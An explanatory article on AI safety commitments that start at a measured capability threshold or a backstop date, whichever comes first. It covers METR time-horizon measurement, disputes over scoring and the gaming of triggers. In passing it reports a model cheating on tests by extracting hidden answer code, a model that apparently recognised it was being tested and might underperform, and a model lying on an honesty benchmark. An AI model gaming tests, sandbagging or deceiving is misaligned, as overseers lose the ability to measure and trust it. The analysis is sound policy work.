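# Commitments triggered by a measured AI capability or a fixed date, whichever comes first

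## What the rule says and what it is for

A capability trigger with a backstop date sets when a promised safety measure must begin. The promise specifies a level of AI capability and a date, and the measure begins at whichever comes first. Car makers similarly tell owners to change the oil after a set mileage or a set number of months. The mileage tracks wear, and the time limit still applies if the odometer breaks. Commitments about AI include a date mainly because tests of AI capability are much less reliable than odometers.

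Suppose a laboratory that develops frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, devotes 10% of its automated research labour (the research its AI systems do) to safety. It promises to raise that share to 30% when its AI systems lead half of its research projects or three years after signing, whichever comes first. This example does not describe an existing policy.

The promise has five parts. The measured signal is the proportion of research projects that AI systems lead, and the threshold is one half. The date is three years after signing. The duty is to devote a higher share of research labour to safety. The fifth part is whoever decides that the duty has started, which the promise does not specify. It could be the laboratory's own board, an outside auditor, or a regulator. The choice matters a great deal for the capability trigger, because somebody has to judge what it means for an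 AI system to "lead" a project, but far less for the date, which anyone can check.

Such a signal is feasible. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures that laboratories could publish: how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The first resembles the signal in the example. The third would help outsiders check whether the laboratory had carried out the duty.

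### Four ways to time a duty

A capability trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that starts a duty once measurement shows that AI systems have a given capability. A backstop date is a calendar date on which the duty starts even if the trigger has not fired. Drafters can use either one alone or join them in two ways:

- Under a trigger alone, the duty starts when the trigger fires, and otherwise never.
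- Under a date alone, the duty starts on the date, whatever AI systems can do by then.
- Under the earlier-of rule, the duty starts at the trigger or on the date, whichever comes first.
- Under the later-of rule, the duty starts only when the condition has been met and the date has passed.

Applied to the laboratory's promise, with its date at three years, the four rules give these starting times:

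| Rule | Trigger fires after 18 months | Trigger fires after 5 years | Trigger never fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 18 months | 5 years | Never |
| Date alone | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Earlier-of | 18 months | 3 years | 3 years |
| Later-of | 3 years | 5 years | Never |

The right-hand column covers both a halt in AI progress and a stalled trigger. A trigger stalls when no one can establish whether the capability threshold has been met, because the test has reached its limit, nobody ran it, or the parties dispute the result. The two situations can look the same from outside for years.

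The date in an earlier-of rule is a floor on protection, because from the third anniversary on the laboratory owes the 30% whatever the measurements show. The commitment can start before that date but not after it. If AI systems lead half of the projects after 18 months, the laboratory cannot wait another 18 months. The drawback of the floor appears in the middle column, where the laboratory moves labour to safety two years before the signal would require it. Whether that is waste depends on how far one trusts the signal.

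A backstop date limits how long a safety measure can wait. Calling it a "deadline" can mislead, because work on slowing AI development also uses that word in another sense. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of such slowdowns, defines a development deadline as a cap on how many months late any new capability may arrive, which limits how much a safety policy can delay AI.

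A backstop date also differs from a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. Both are written as a date and take effect without a further decision, but if nobody acts, a backstop date increases the laboratory's obligations while a sunset clause reduces them. One agreement can contain both. For instance, it could require a safety share that rises no later than year three and lapses in year ten.

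### If-then commitments

The trigger half of the rule comes from a form of promise that AI companies began to publish in late 2023. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment explains the form in detail and calls it an "if-then commitment", a term he credits to another paper. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them in place. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a malicious novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. Once a model has that "tripwire" capability, its developer may deploy it only where determined users would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. Because tests are imprecise, he suggests a buffer, so that the duty can start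 when evaluations show that a model is near the tripwire.

This form of commitment has since spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes if-then commitments as a key part of the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish. It adds that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warning alerts, or that they could not rule out further tests showing that a model had crossed a threshold.

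Karnofsky sees part of the appeal of a capability trigger as political. People who expect a dangerous capability soon can sign because they think the mitigations will follow soon. People who expect it late or never can sign the same text because they think they will have to do little beyond running the tests. Adding a backstop date makes the promise firmer but harder to agree on, because a sceptic who signs the laboratory's promise will have to fulfil it in year three even if he turns out to be right about AI.

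A fixed date makes sense for research, though the original commitments did without one, because research results have to exist before the danger does. A safeguard against a capability that no model has yet protects nobody, and Karnofsky considers it a merit of his scheme that it does not restrict less capable models. But when he wrote, training models to refuse harmful requests reliably, without refusing nearly everything, was an open problem, with no guarantee of a solution within any particular time. A laboratory that begins such work only when a test detects the capability may begin too late, even if the test is accurate.

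### Why a laboratory would raise its safety share

AI is automating a growing range of research tasks. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, divides the abilities this requires into software engineering, which means writing the code for experiments and training runs, and research taste, which means deciding which experiments are worth trying. IFP finds that AI models are improving fast at both, with clearer evidence for software engineering. It also reports that the effect on overall AI progress is unsettled, because Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests a new, faster trend, while independent benchmarking by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

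The worry is that capabilities will advance faster than the work that keeps systems under control. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that AI capabilities may start to advance so fast that people can no longer understand or control the new systems. A constant safety share gives some protection against this, since 10% of a fast-growing total also grows fast. The argument for a larger share therefore depends on the danger growing faster than the total.

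Gan's *Risk Ceilings* quantifies that possibility. In its model, a more capable system is more likely to pursue goals its developers did not intend and is better able to escape control, so the hazard rises with capability. By the end of the modelled period, the monthly hazard without added safety knowledge is about 57 times the regulator's ceiling. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard almost six times, which takes at least 17.2 months even if the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety. These figures rest on a forecasting group's judgments, not on measurement. The lesson for the laboratory's promise is that the research comes first and takes more than a year.

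Automated labour is also easier to move than human labour. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic on how much its security and red-teaming teams had to increase hiring to prepare for its next safety level. Automated researchers run on chips, and Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a filing in which Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among uses. Raising safety's share of automated labour from 10% to 30% within weeks is therefore largely a decision about allocation, whereas such a jump would be hard to imagine with human staff. Somebody would still have to find useful safety projects for three times the labour.

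Capability research may slow less than the jump suggests. Its share of the automated labour falls from 90% to 70%. If research speed rises with the square root of its resources, as in Gan's scenario, capability research would slow by about 12% while safety labour tripled. This calculation treats labour and computing power as interchangeable, which is only roughly true.

Raising the share *as capabilities grow* is more open to dispute than raising it at all. In the same study, Gan finds that if a laboratory does safety work by serving its customers less, that work should come early, relative to the computing power that customers keep. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the future danger, and as models improve, customers lose more from each unit withdrawn. The result can fail if safety research quickly becomes more productive, and it concerns labour taken from customers, whereas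 the laboratory's promise takes labour from capability research. Even so, it counts against a schedule that saves most of the safety effort for the most capable systems. By contrast, *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgments Gan uses, argues that extra time is worth most late in the process, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research. A single increase with a deadline falls between these positions, because it lets the share respond to capability without making all of the extra effort wait for proof of that capability.

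### Existing proposals

Several companies and authors have proposed parts of such a promise. Some specify a share of resources but no trigger. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan cites both as forerunners of the present proposals. The four years in OpenAI's pledge are the period for using the computing power, not a backstop date.

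Other proposals name a trigger. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* recommends that, unless protective measures are in place, a laboratory pause development once AI has doubled the pace of software progress, fitting three years' worth into 18 months. IFP would have the government set thresholds for automated AI research and encourage any laboratory that exceeds one to move resources towards safety or towards wider use of existing AI. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to the laboratory's promise. It names no year, but asks for a quarter of computing power to go to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, and for the share to rise with further capabilities. The post takes one attack as its benchmark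 for damage and puts GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model at the time of that attack, at 169 on the index.

The AI Futures Project has the most developed plan. It suggests that companies spend a minimum of about 5% of their computing power on safety research at first and 25% later. They would publish the results, so they would gain little by passing off capability work as safety. The 25% is a share of all computing power, whereas the 30% in the example is a share of research labour. Because the plan reserves 70% of computing power for customers and leaves 5% for capability research, safety would take five-sixths of the computing power spent on research, far more than the laboratory's promise requires. Any real agreement would have to specify what its percentage is a share of and what counts as safety work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a strict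 rule that any computing that advances capabilities counts as capability work, even if it also serves safety. They also propose that an outside auditor verify the shares companies publish.

Political agreements have so far not included this kind of rule. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded outside evaluators, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Six companies signed the White House Accord later that month. Its four voluntary commitments, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, are internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessment and a board committee to receive the reports. None of the four commitments sets a safety share or a date for raising one.

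No known proposal from a laboratory, government or independent author combines a capability trigger with a backstop date for research labour. One may well exist, since several of the texts above are only months or weeks old. The form has an industry precedent in a 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, which used a "whichever is first" clause to set when certain research rights end.

The AI Futures Project's plan shows why one might want to combine the two triggers. It would begin aggressive slowing roughly when AI fully automates software engineering, and its forecasters' median dates for that milestone run from 2027 to 2030. They warn that a strategy of waiting for the milestone might never be carried out, because the government could change its mind or because even more dangerous milestones could pass before everyone agreed that this one had. They therefore propose piloting a safety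 minimum of 5–20% immediately, which amounts to using today's date as the only trigger.

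## How a capability trigger stalls, is disputed or is delayed on purpose

Before a new capability can trigger a duty, someone has to run a test, score the results, compare the score with the threshold and declare that the threshold has been met. Stalls usually begin with the test, while disputes arise later, over how to score a result or what the threshold means. A developer that wants to delay the duty can interfere at any of these four steps, and outsiders may mistake the delay for an unintended stall or a sincere disagreement.

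### When the test reaches its limit

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models and produces the chart that *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) calls the most famous in AI. The chart plots each model's 50% time horizon, a measure METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the model itself usually works much faster than a person.

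METR explains its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that carries its latest results. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each task to the model six times and fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

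To estimate *h*, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. If a model completes nearly everything, a horizon of 50 hours fits the results about as well as one of 500, so the results give a lower bound for *h* but no upper bound. Lee describes this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

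Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. With so few long tasks, the analyst's modelling choices can affect the estimates noticeably. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

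METR's task suite reached its limit in May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that the model could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

If a promise took effect once a model's horizon reached 40 hours, a working week, a result of "at least 16 hours" would not settle whether it applied, because the model's horizon could be 17 hours or 70. The same result would show that a 12-hour threshold had been met. But drafters usually set thresholds above what present models can do, where testers have the fewest tasks.

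A trigger also stalls when nobody runs the test. In early September, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. METR has limited capacity, typically needs at least one or two weeks for a measurement, and publishes only estimates it can stand behind. Requiring tests at set intervals would help with missing tests, but not with a test that no longer has hard enough tasks.

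METR extended its range in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

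Just over six months had passed since the notice about unreliable values. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart. If horizons kept growing at that rate, they roughly tripled in that period, and METR's public chart could not reliably show the increase.

New tasks can also change what the time horizon measures. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) points out that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight than for software tasks. A commitment that cites "METR's time horizon" could therefore be triggered, or fail to be triggered, because METR had changed the mix of tasks. The commitment needs to specify a version of the measure and what happens if METR retires that version.

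### When the same results support different verdicts

A test can also produce plenty of results without an agreed score. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon METR (2026) obtained depends on how one counts such attempts:

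| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

An attempt in which the model steals the answer can be counted as a failure, because the model has not done the task. It can also be counted as a success, because finding an answer in hidden code takes skill, perhaps the kind that a threshold for dangerous capabilities should register. Leaving such attempts out avoids that choice, but it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. If the threshold were 40 hours, the duty would start under either alternative but not under the standard method. METR considers none of the three numbers robust.

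METR nevertheless reached a conclusion, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research, or that it met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In the LessWrong debate about *How to game the METR plot*, one commenter similarly defends the trend, granting that current measurements are noisy and easy to game but arguing that six years of data and replications elsewhere still support exponential growth. Such evidence is a good reason to trust a forecast but weaker support for a judgment about a single model, because a trigger exists partly to catch a model that departs from the trend.

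Clearer wording would remove some disputes. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects criticisms of company safety policies, including that observers could reasonably disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons means in OpenAI's framework. It cites a British government recommendation that thresholds rest on "specific, testable observations", so that observers with the same information would agree. But even a threshold that seems to meet this standard, such as a 40-hour horizon, can lead to disputes about scoring. The runs of GPT-5.6 Sol can be scored as either meeting that threshold or falling short of it.

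An outside tester may not produce a ruling either. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it had ten business days of access for capability tests, and it stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block risk conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reports that it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

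### Reading the laboratory's trigger from real figures

The laboratory in the running example uses a different kind of signal, the share of research projects that AI systems lead. On Anthropic's comparable index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes the figure among the points on which a critic challenged the company.

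On this index, the laboratory would be about halfway to its threshold. Another six months of growth at the same rate would bring the index to one half, long before the third anniversary.

A board that preferred to wait could cite other evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they heard that research there advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. If an AI system "leads" a project only when it chooses the question and judges the answer without help, the AI-led share could be far below 26%. Anthropic's figure covers research work, but the laboratory's promise counts projects, so many small AI-led projects could take the laboratory past one half while people still led most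 of the work.

Anthropic also applies its own test of whether AI has made its research twice as fast. In its public risk report of August 2026, it put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version of the report. The central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September, Anthropic again found no sustained twofold acceleration.

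In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range of results behind that conclusion, and Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the earlier estimates from Anthropic's system cards:

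| Estimate | Speed-up | Source |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | Mowshowitz |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 | Mowshowitz |
| METR, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Bot Mutiny |
| METR, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | Bot Mutiny |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |

Several of these ranges include a factor of two, and whether the threshold has been met also depends on what caused the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If research now runs at twice the old pace and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. A twofold threshold would then be met if it counts the total speed-up, but not if it counts only AI's contribution. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*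 reports that users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. METR treated such answers as very weak evidence, so they don't settle the question.

People who know the evidence well still disagree. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reads her colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, and agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that AI is speeding up the research but finds it "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development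 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The public can hardly judge who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even with full access, METR thought much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

A doubling of research speed would not by itself start the laboratory's duty. If people led every project and used AI systems as very good assistants, the share of AI-led projects would be zero, however fast the research went. Before signing, the laboratory would need to decide whether it fears faster research or research led by AI.

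### Delaying the trigger on purpose

Gaming means acting on the measurement, its timing or its definition so that the trigger fires later than the capability warrants. Companies have a clear motive to do this. Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe that the company made unreasonable calls. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and describes several cases in which companies interpreted their own rules in their favour. Gallagher is a critic who writes for the Midas Project, which tracks violations of such policies, so this account is better evidence of what the companies did than of why.

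A developer can keep a score low by testing a model at less than full strength. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, with suitable tools and enough computing time. METR tries different set-ups on a small set of tasks before the main test, and afterwards checks that the model had a large enough budget. A developer that skimps on this work gets a lower score without falsifying anything. Intent is hard to prove because a careless test and a dishonest one can look the same in the records. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that seven of twelve company policies have provisions on full elicitation.

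Postponing a test has much the same effect. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. If so, the public had access to that model for seven days while Google cited its predecessor's evaluation.

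A company can also redefine the threshold, or what follows from crossing it. In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that classification, meaning safeguards against a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and held that these safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. This reading added a second condition to a trigger that had already been met, and the second condition was stalled because OpenAI said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler examined the text independently of OpenAI and found no ambiguity in it.

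Definitions also change between versions of a policy. In 2025, Anthropic promised new protections if a model could fully automate the role of an entry-level researcher or speed up scaling too much, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. By August 2026, its public assessment depended on the factor of two. Such a change makes verdicts from different years hard to compare, though it need not be gaming, since a number may be easier to check than a job description.

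The clearest case of narrowed scope is xAI's. Its framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater when models act as agents. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. A company that tuned its models to the limit would produce results like this, but one such result is weak evidence that xAI did so.

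The laboratory could use similar methods. It could name a person as head of every project, whatever that person did, or leave out projects that use unreleased models. Leaving out those projects might look like a technical choice, but in Anthropic's case newer unreleased models account for the difference between a speed-up of 1.7 and one of 1.9.

Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and a model that does so could perform below its ability. The trigger would then fire late even if everyone at the laboratory had acted in good faith. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. The year before, METR had examined GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and judged it unlikely (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

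### Acting when nobody can rule the capability out

Defenders of capability triggers reply that a developer need not wait for proof of a capability and can act as soon as it cannot rule the capability out. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, describes a company that holds back its strongest safeguards as making an "inability argument", that its model is not capable of the harm in question. To support this argument, testers must set harder and harder tasks until the model starts to fail. Painter warned in early 2025 that such tasks were becoming difficult to make. When testers run out of them, the argument loses its support, and the company has reason to apply the safeguards.

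OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra as a precaution before it had confirmed the model's capability level. On 7 August 2026, before the model's release, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its framework requires safeguards during development at that level, regardless of release plans. Reuters reported at the time that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical classification 25 days after the announcement, on 1 September.

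The standard works well against stalling. A result of "at least 16 hours" would trigger a duty set at 40 hours, because the test cannot rule out 40. Companies also have less reason to test weakly, since a poor test rules out very little. Applied to Anthropic's factor of two, the standard could have reversed the August verdict, because a company that privately finds it "plausible" that it exceeds the threshold has not ruled that out, even if its central estimate is lower.

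It leaves the developer to decide how much doubt is enough. No test can exclude a capability with certainty, so a literal reading would start every duty immediately, and any workable version needs a lower standard. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, but it still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. A more cautious tester could have declined to draw that conclusion from the same estimates.

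Deciding as a precaution that a trigger has been met does not settle what the commitment then requires. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, but a dispute over misalignment safeguards still followed.

Under this standard, the laboratory would have to raise its safety share once it could no longer show that AI systems led fewer than half of its projects. It could probably still show that now, because AI systems lead 26% of its projects on a generous definition of "lead" and far fewer on a strict one. If the two definitions later gave 60% and 45%, it could not, unless it first dismissed the generous one as unreasonable. Under the promise, the laboratory makes that decision itself until the third anniversary, when the duty starts under either definition.

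## How the trigger and the date together set the start

Three times, each in years from signing, determine whether a duty starts early or late. Let *C* be the time at which the capability arrives, *M* the time at which the trigger fires and *D* the backstop date. Under the earlier-of rule the duty starts at

*S* = min(*M*, *D*),

the smaller of *M* and *D*. The later-of rule uses the larger of the two.

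In the laboratory's promise, *C* is when its AI systems actually lead half of its research projects, as the parties understood that definition when they signed. Nobody can observe *C* directly, but people can observe *M*, the day the decision-maker declares that the systems have met the threshold. With perfect measurement, *M* would equal *C*. A stalled trigger, a dispute or gaming makes *M* later than *C*, possibly without limit, and a false alarm makes it earlier. If the need for the duty begins when the capability arrives, a start *S* is late by *S* − *C* years if it comes after *C*, and early by *C* − *S* years if it comes before.

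### What the date guarantees

Since *S* can never be later than *D*, a capability that arrives before the date leaves the duty at most *D* − *C* years late. A capability that arrives on or after the date finds the duty already in force, so the late start is zero. In one line,

late start ≤ max(*D* − *C*, 0).

The bound holds for any value of *M*, even if the test is poor, nobody runs it, or the laboratory cheats. Suppose the date is three years after signing. If the capability arrives after one year, the duty starts at most two years late, and if it arrives after two and a half years, the duty starts at most six months late. The delay can't exceed three years unless the capability existed before the parties signed. A trigger alone gives no such limit, because *M* − *C* can be any length.

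Adding a date to a trigger changes the start from *M* to min(*M*, *D*), which is never later than *M*. The date therefore cannot make a late start later or correct an early one. It changes the start only if the trigger has not fired by *D*, in which case it brings the start forward by *M* − *D* years. Any part of that interval after *C* is lateness avoided, and any part before *C* is extra time under a duty that nobody yet needs. A drafter who adds a date accepts more early starts in return for fewer and shorter late ones.

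### Five cases

The table applies the four timing rules to five invented cases, with the fixed date set at three years. In the gamed case, the laboratory delays the trigger by three years. In the disputed case, the parties argue for a year and a half before they agree that the trigger has fired.

| Case | *C* | *M* | Trigger alone | Date alone | Earlier-of | Later-of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
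| Prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 (on time) | 3 (2 late) | 1 (on time) | 3 (2 late) |
| Gamed | 1 | 4 | 4 (3 late) | 3 (2 late) | 3 (2 late) | 4 (3 late) |
| Disputed | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 (1.5 late) | 3 (1 late) | 3 (1 late) | 3.5 (1.5 late) |
| Slow progress | 6 | 6 | 6 (on time) | 3 (3 early) | 3 (3 early) | 6 (on time) |
| False alarm | 5 | 1 | 1 (4 early) | 3 (2 early) | 1 (4 early) | 3 (2 early) |
| Total years late | | | 4.5 | 5 | 3 | 6.5 |
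| Total years early | | | 4 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The earlier-of rule has the fewest years late and the most years early. Compared with the trigger alone, it removes one late year in the gamed case and half a late year in the disputed case, but adds three early years in the slow-progress case. If the five cases were equally likely, the date would be worth adding only if a late year were more than twice as bad as an early one.

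The date gives only limited protection against gaming. If the capability arrives after one year, the laboratory still starts two years late, at the three-year date. A two-year date would have limited the delay to one year. The date doesn't help against a false alarm, because the trigger has already started the duty by the time the date arrives.

In every row, the later-of rule starts the duty at whichever of *M* and *D* the earlier-of rule did not use, so it suits someone who minds early starts more than late ones. In these five cases, it does the least total harm of the four rules only if each year early does more harm than each year late.

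### Choosing the date

To judge whether three years is a good date, a drafter needs the probability of each arrival time and a measure of the harm from each kind of error, which the five invented cases don't provide. Let *a* be the harm from each year the start is early, and *b* the harm from each year it is late. For the laboratory, *a* is mainly the capability research it gives up, and *b* is the added danger of having too little safety research under way.

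Now consider postponing the date by one day. If the trigger fires before the date, the postponement changes nothing. If the trigger is still silent, the duty starts a day later. That saves a day of unnecessary duty if the capability has not arrived, and adds a day of lateness if it has. Let *p* be the probability that the capability has already arrived, given that the trigger is silent. The expected saving from the extra day is proportional to *a*(1 − *p*) and the expected loss to *bp*. Soon after signing, *p* is small and postponement pays. The best date is the one at which saving and loss are equal, which gives *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), or in full

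P(*C* ≤ *D*, given *M* > *D*) = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If starting a year late is four times as bad as starting a year early, the right-hand side is one fifth. The duty should then start, even without a signal, once there is a 20% chance that the capability is present and the trigger has missed it.

Other fields use both parts of this result. When there is no trigger, *p* is the probability that the capability has arrived by the date, and the best date is a quantile of the forecast. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the same answer for anyone whose losses grow in proportion to the error but at different rates for overestimates and underestimates, such as an electricity grid operator deciding how much reserve to hold. It traces the result to Koenker and Bassett in 1978. The idea of acting once a hidden change is probable enough is older. *Bandit Change-Point Detection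 for Real-Time Monitoring High-Dimensional Data Under Sampling Control* (2020) credits Shiryaev, who in 1963 solved the problem of when to raise an alarm about a change visible only through noisy data. His solution is to raise it as soon as the probability that the change has occurred passes a threshold. His threshold differs from *a*/(*a* + *b*) because he assigned the same penalty to every false alarm, however early it came.

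### A worked example

Suppose the capability arrives at a constant rate of 0.25 a year. The average wait is then four years, and the chance that it has not arrived by time *D* is e^(−0.25*D*). Suppose also that the trigger has probability *q* of firing as soon as the capability arrives and otherwise never fires, and that *b* = 4*a*. These numbers are illustrative.

A silent trigger on the date has two possible explanations. The capability may not have arrived, which has probability e^(−0.25*D*), or it may have arrived unnoticed, which has probability (1 − *q*)(1 − e^(−0.25*D*)). At the best date, the second probability is one quarter of the first, because the odds must equal *a*/*b*. Solving for *D* gives

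*D* = 4 ln(1 + 0.25/(1 − *q*)).

| Chance *q* that the trigger catches the arrival | Best date (years) | Chance that the capability has arrived by then | Chance that the trigger is still silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 33% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 56% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 71% | 36% |

The easiest way to check the row for *q* = 0.8 is to count outcomes across 900 equally likely futures. By the best date, the capability has arrived in 500 of them, and the trigger has fired in 400 of those but not in the other 100. In the remaining 400 futures, the capability has not arrived and the trigger has not fired. The trigger has therefore not fired in 500 futures, and the capability is already present in 100 of those, or one fifth.

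The less someone trusts the trigger, the earlier the date should be. Someone who thinks the trigger will catch nine arrivals in ten can set the date five years out, since if it hasn't fired by then, that is good evidence that the capability hasn't arrived. Someone who expects it to catch only half should set the date about 19 months out. A trigger that never missed would need no date. The laboratory's choice of three years is best if *q* is about 0.78.

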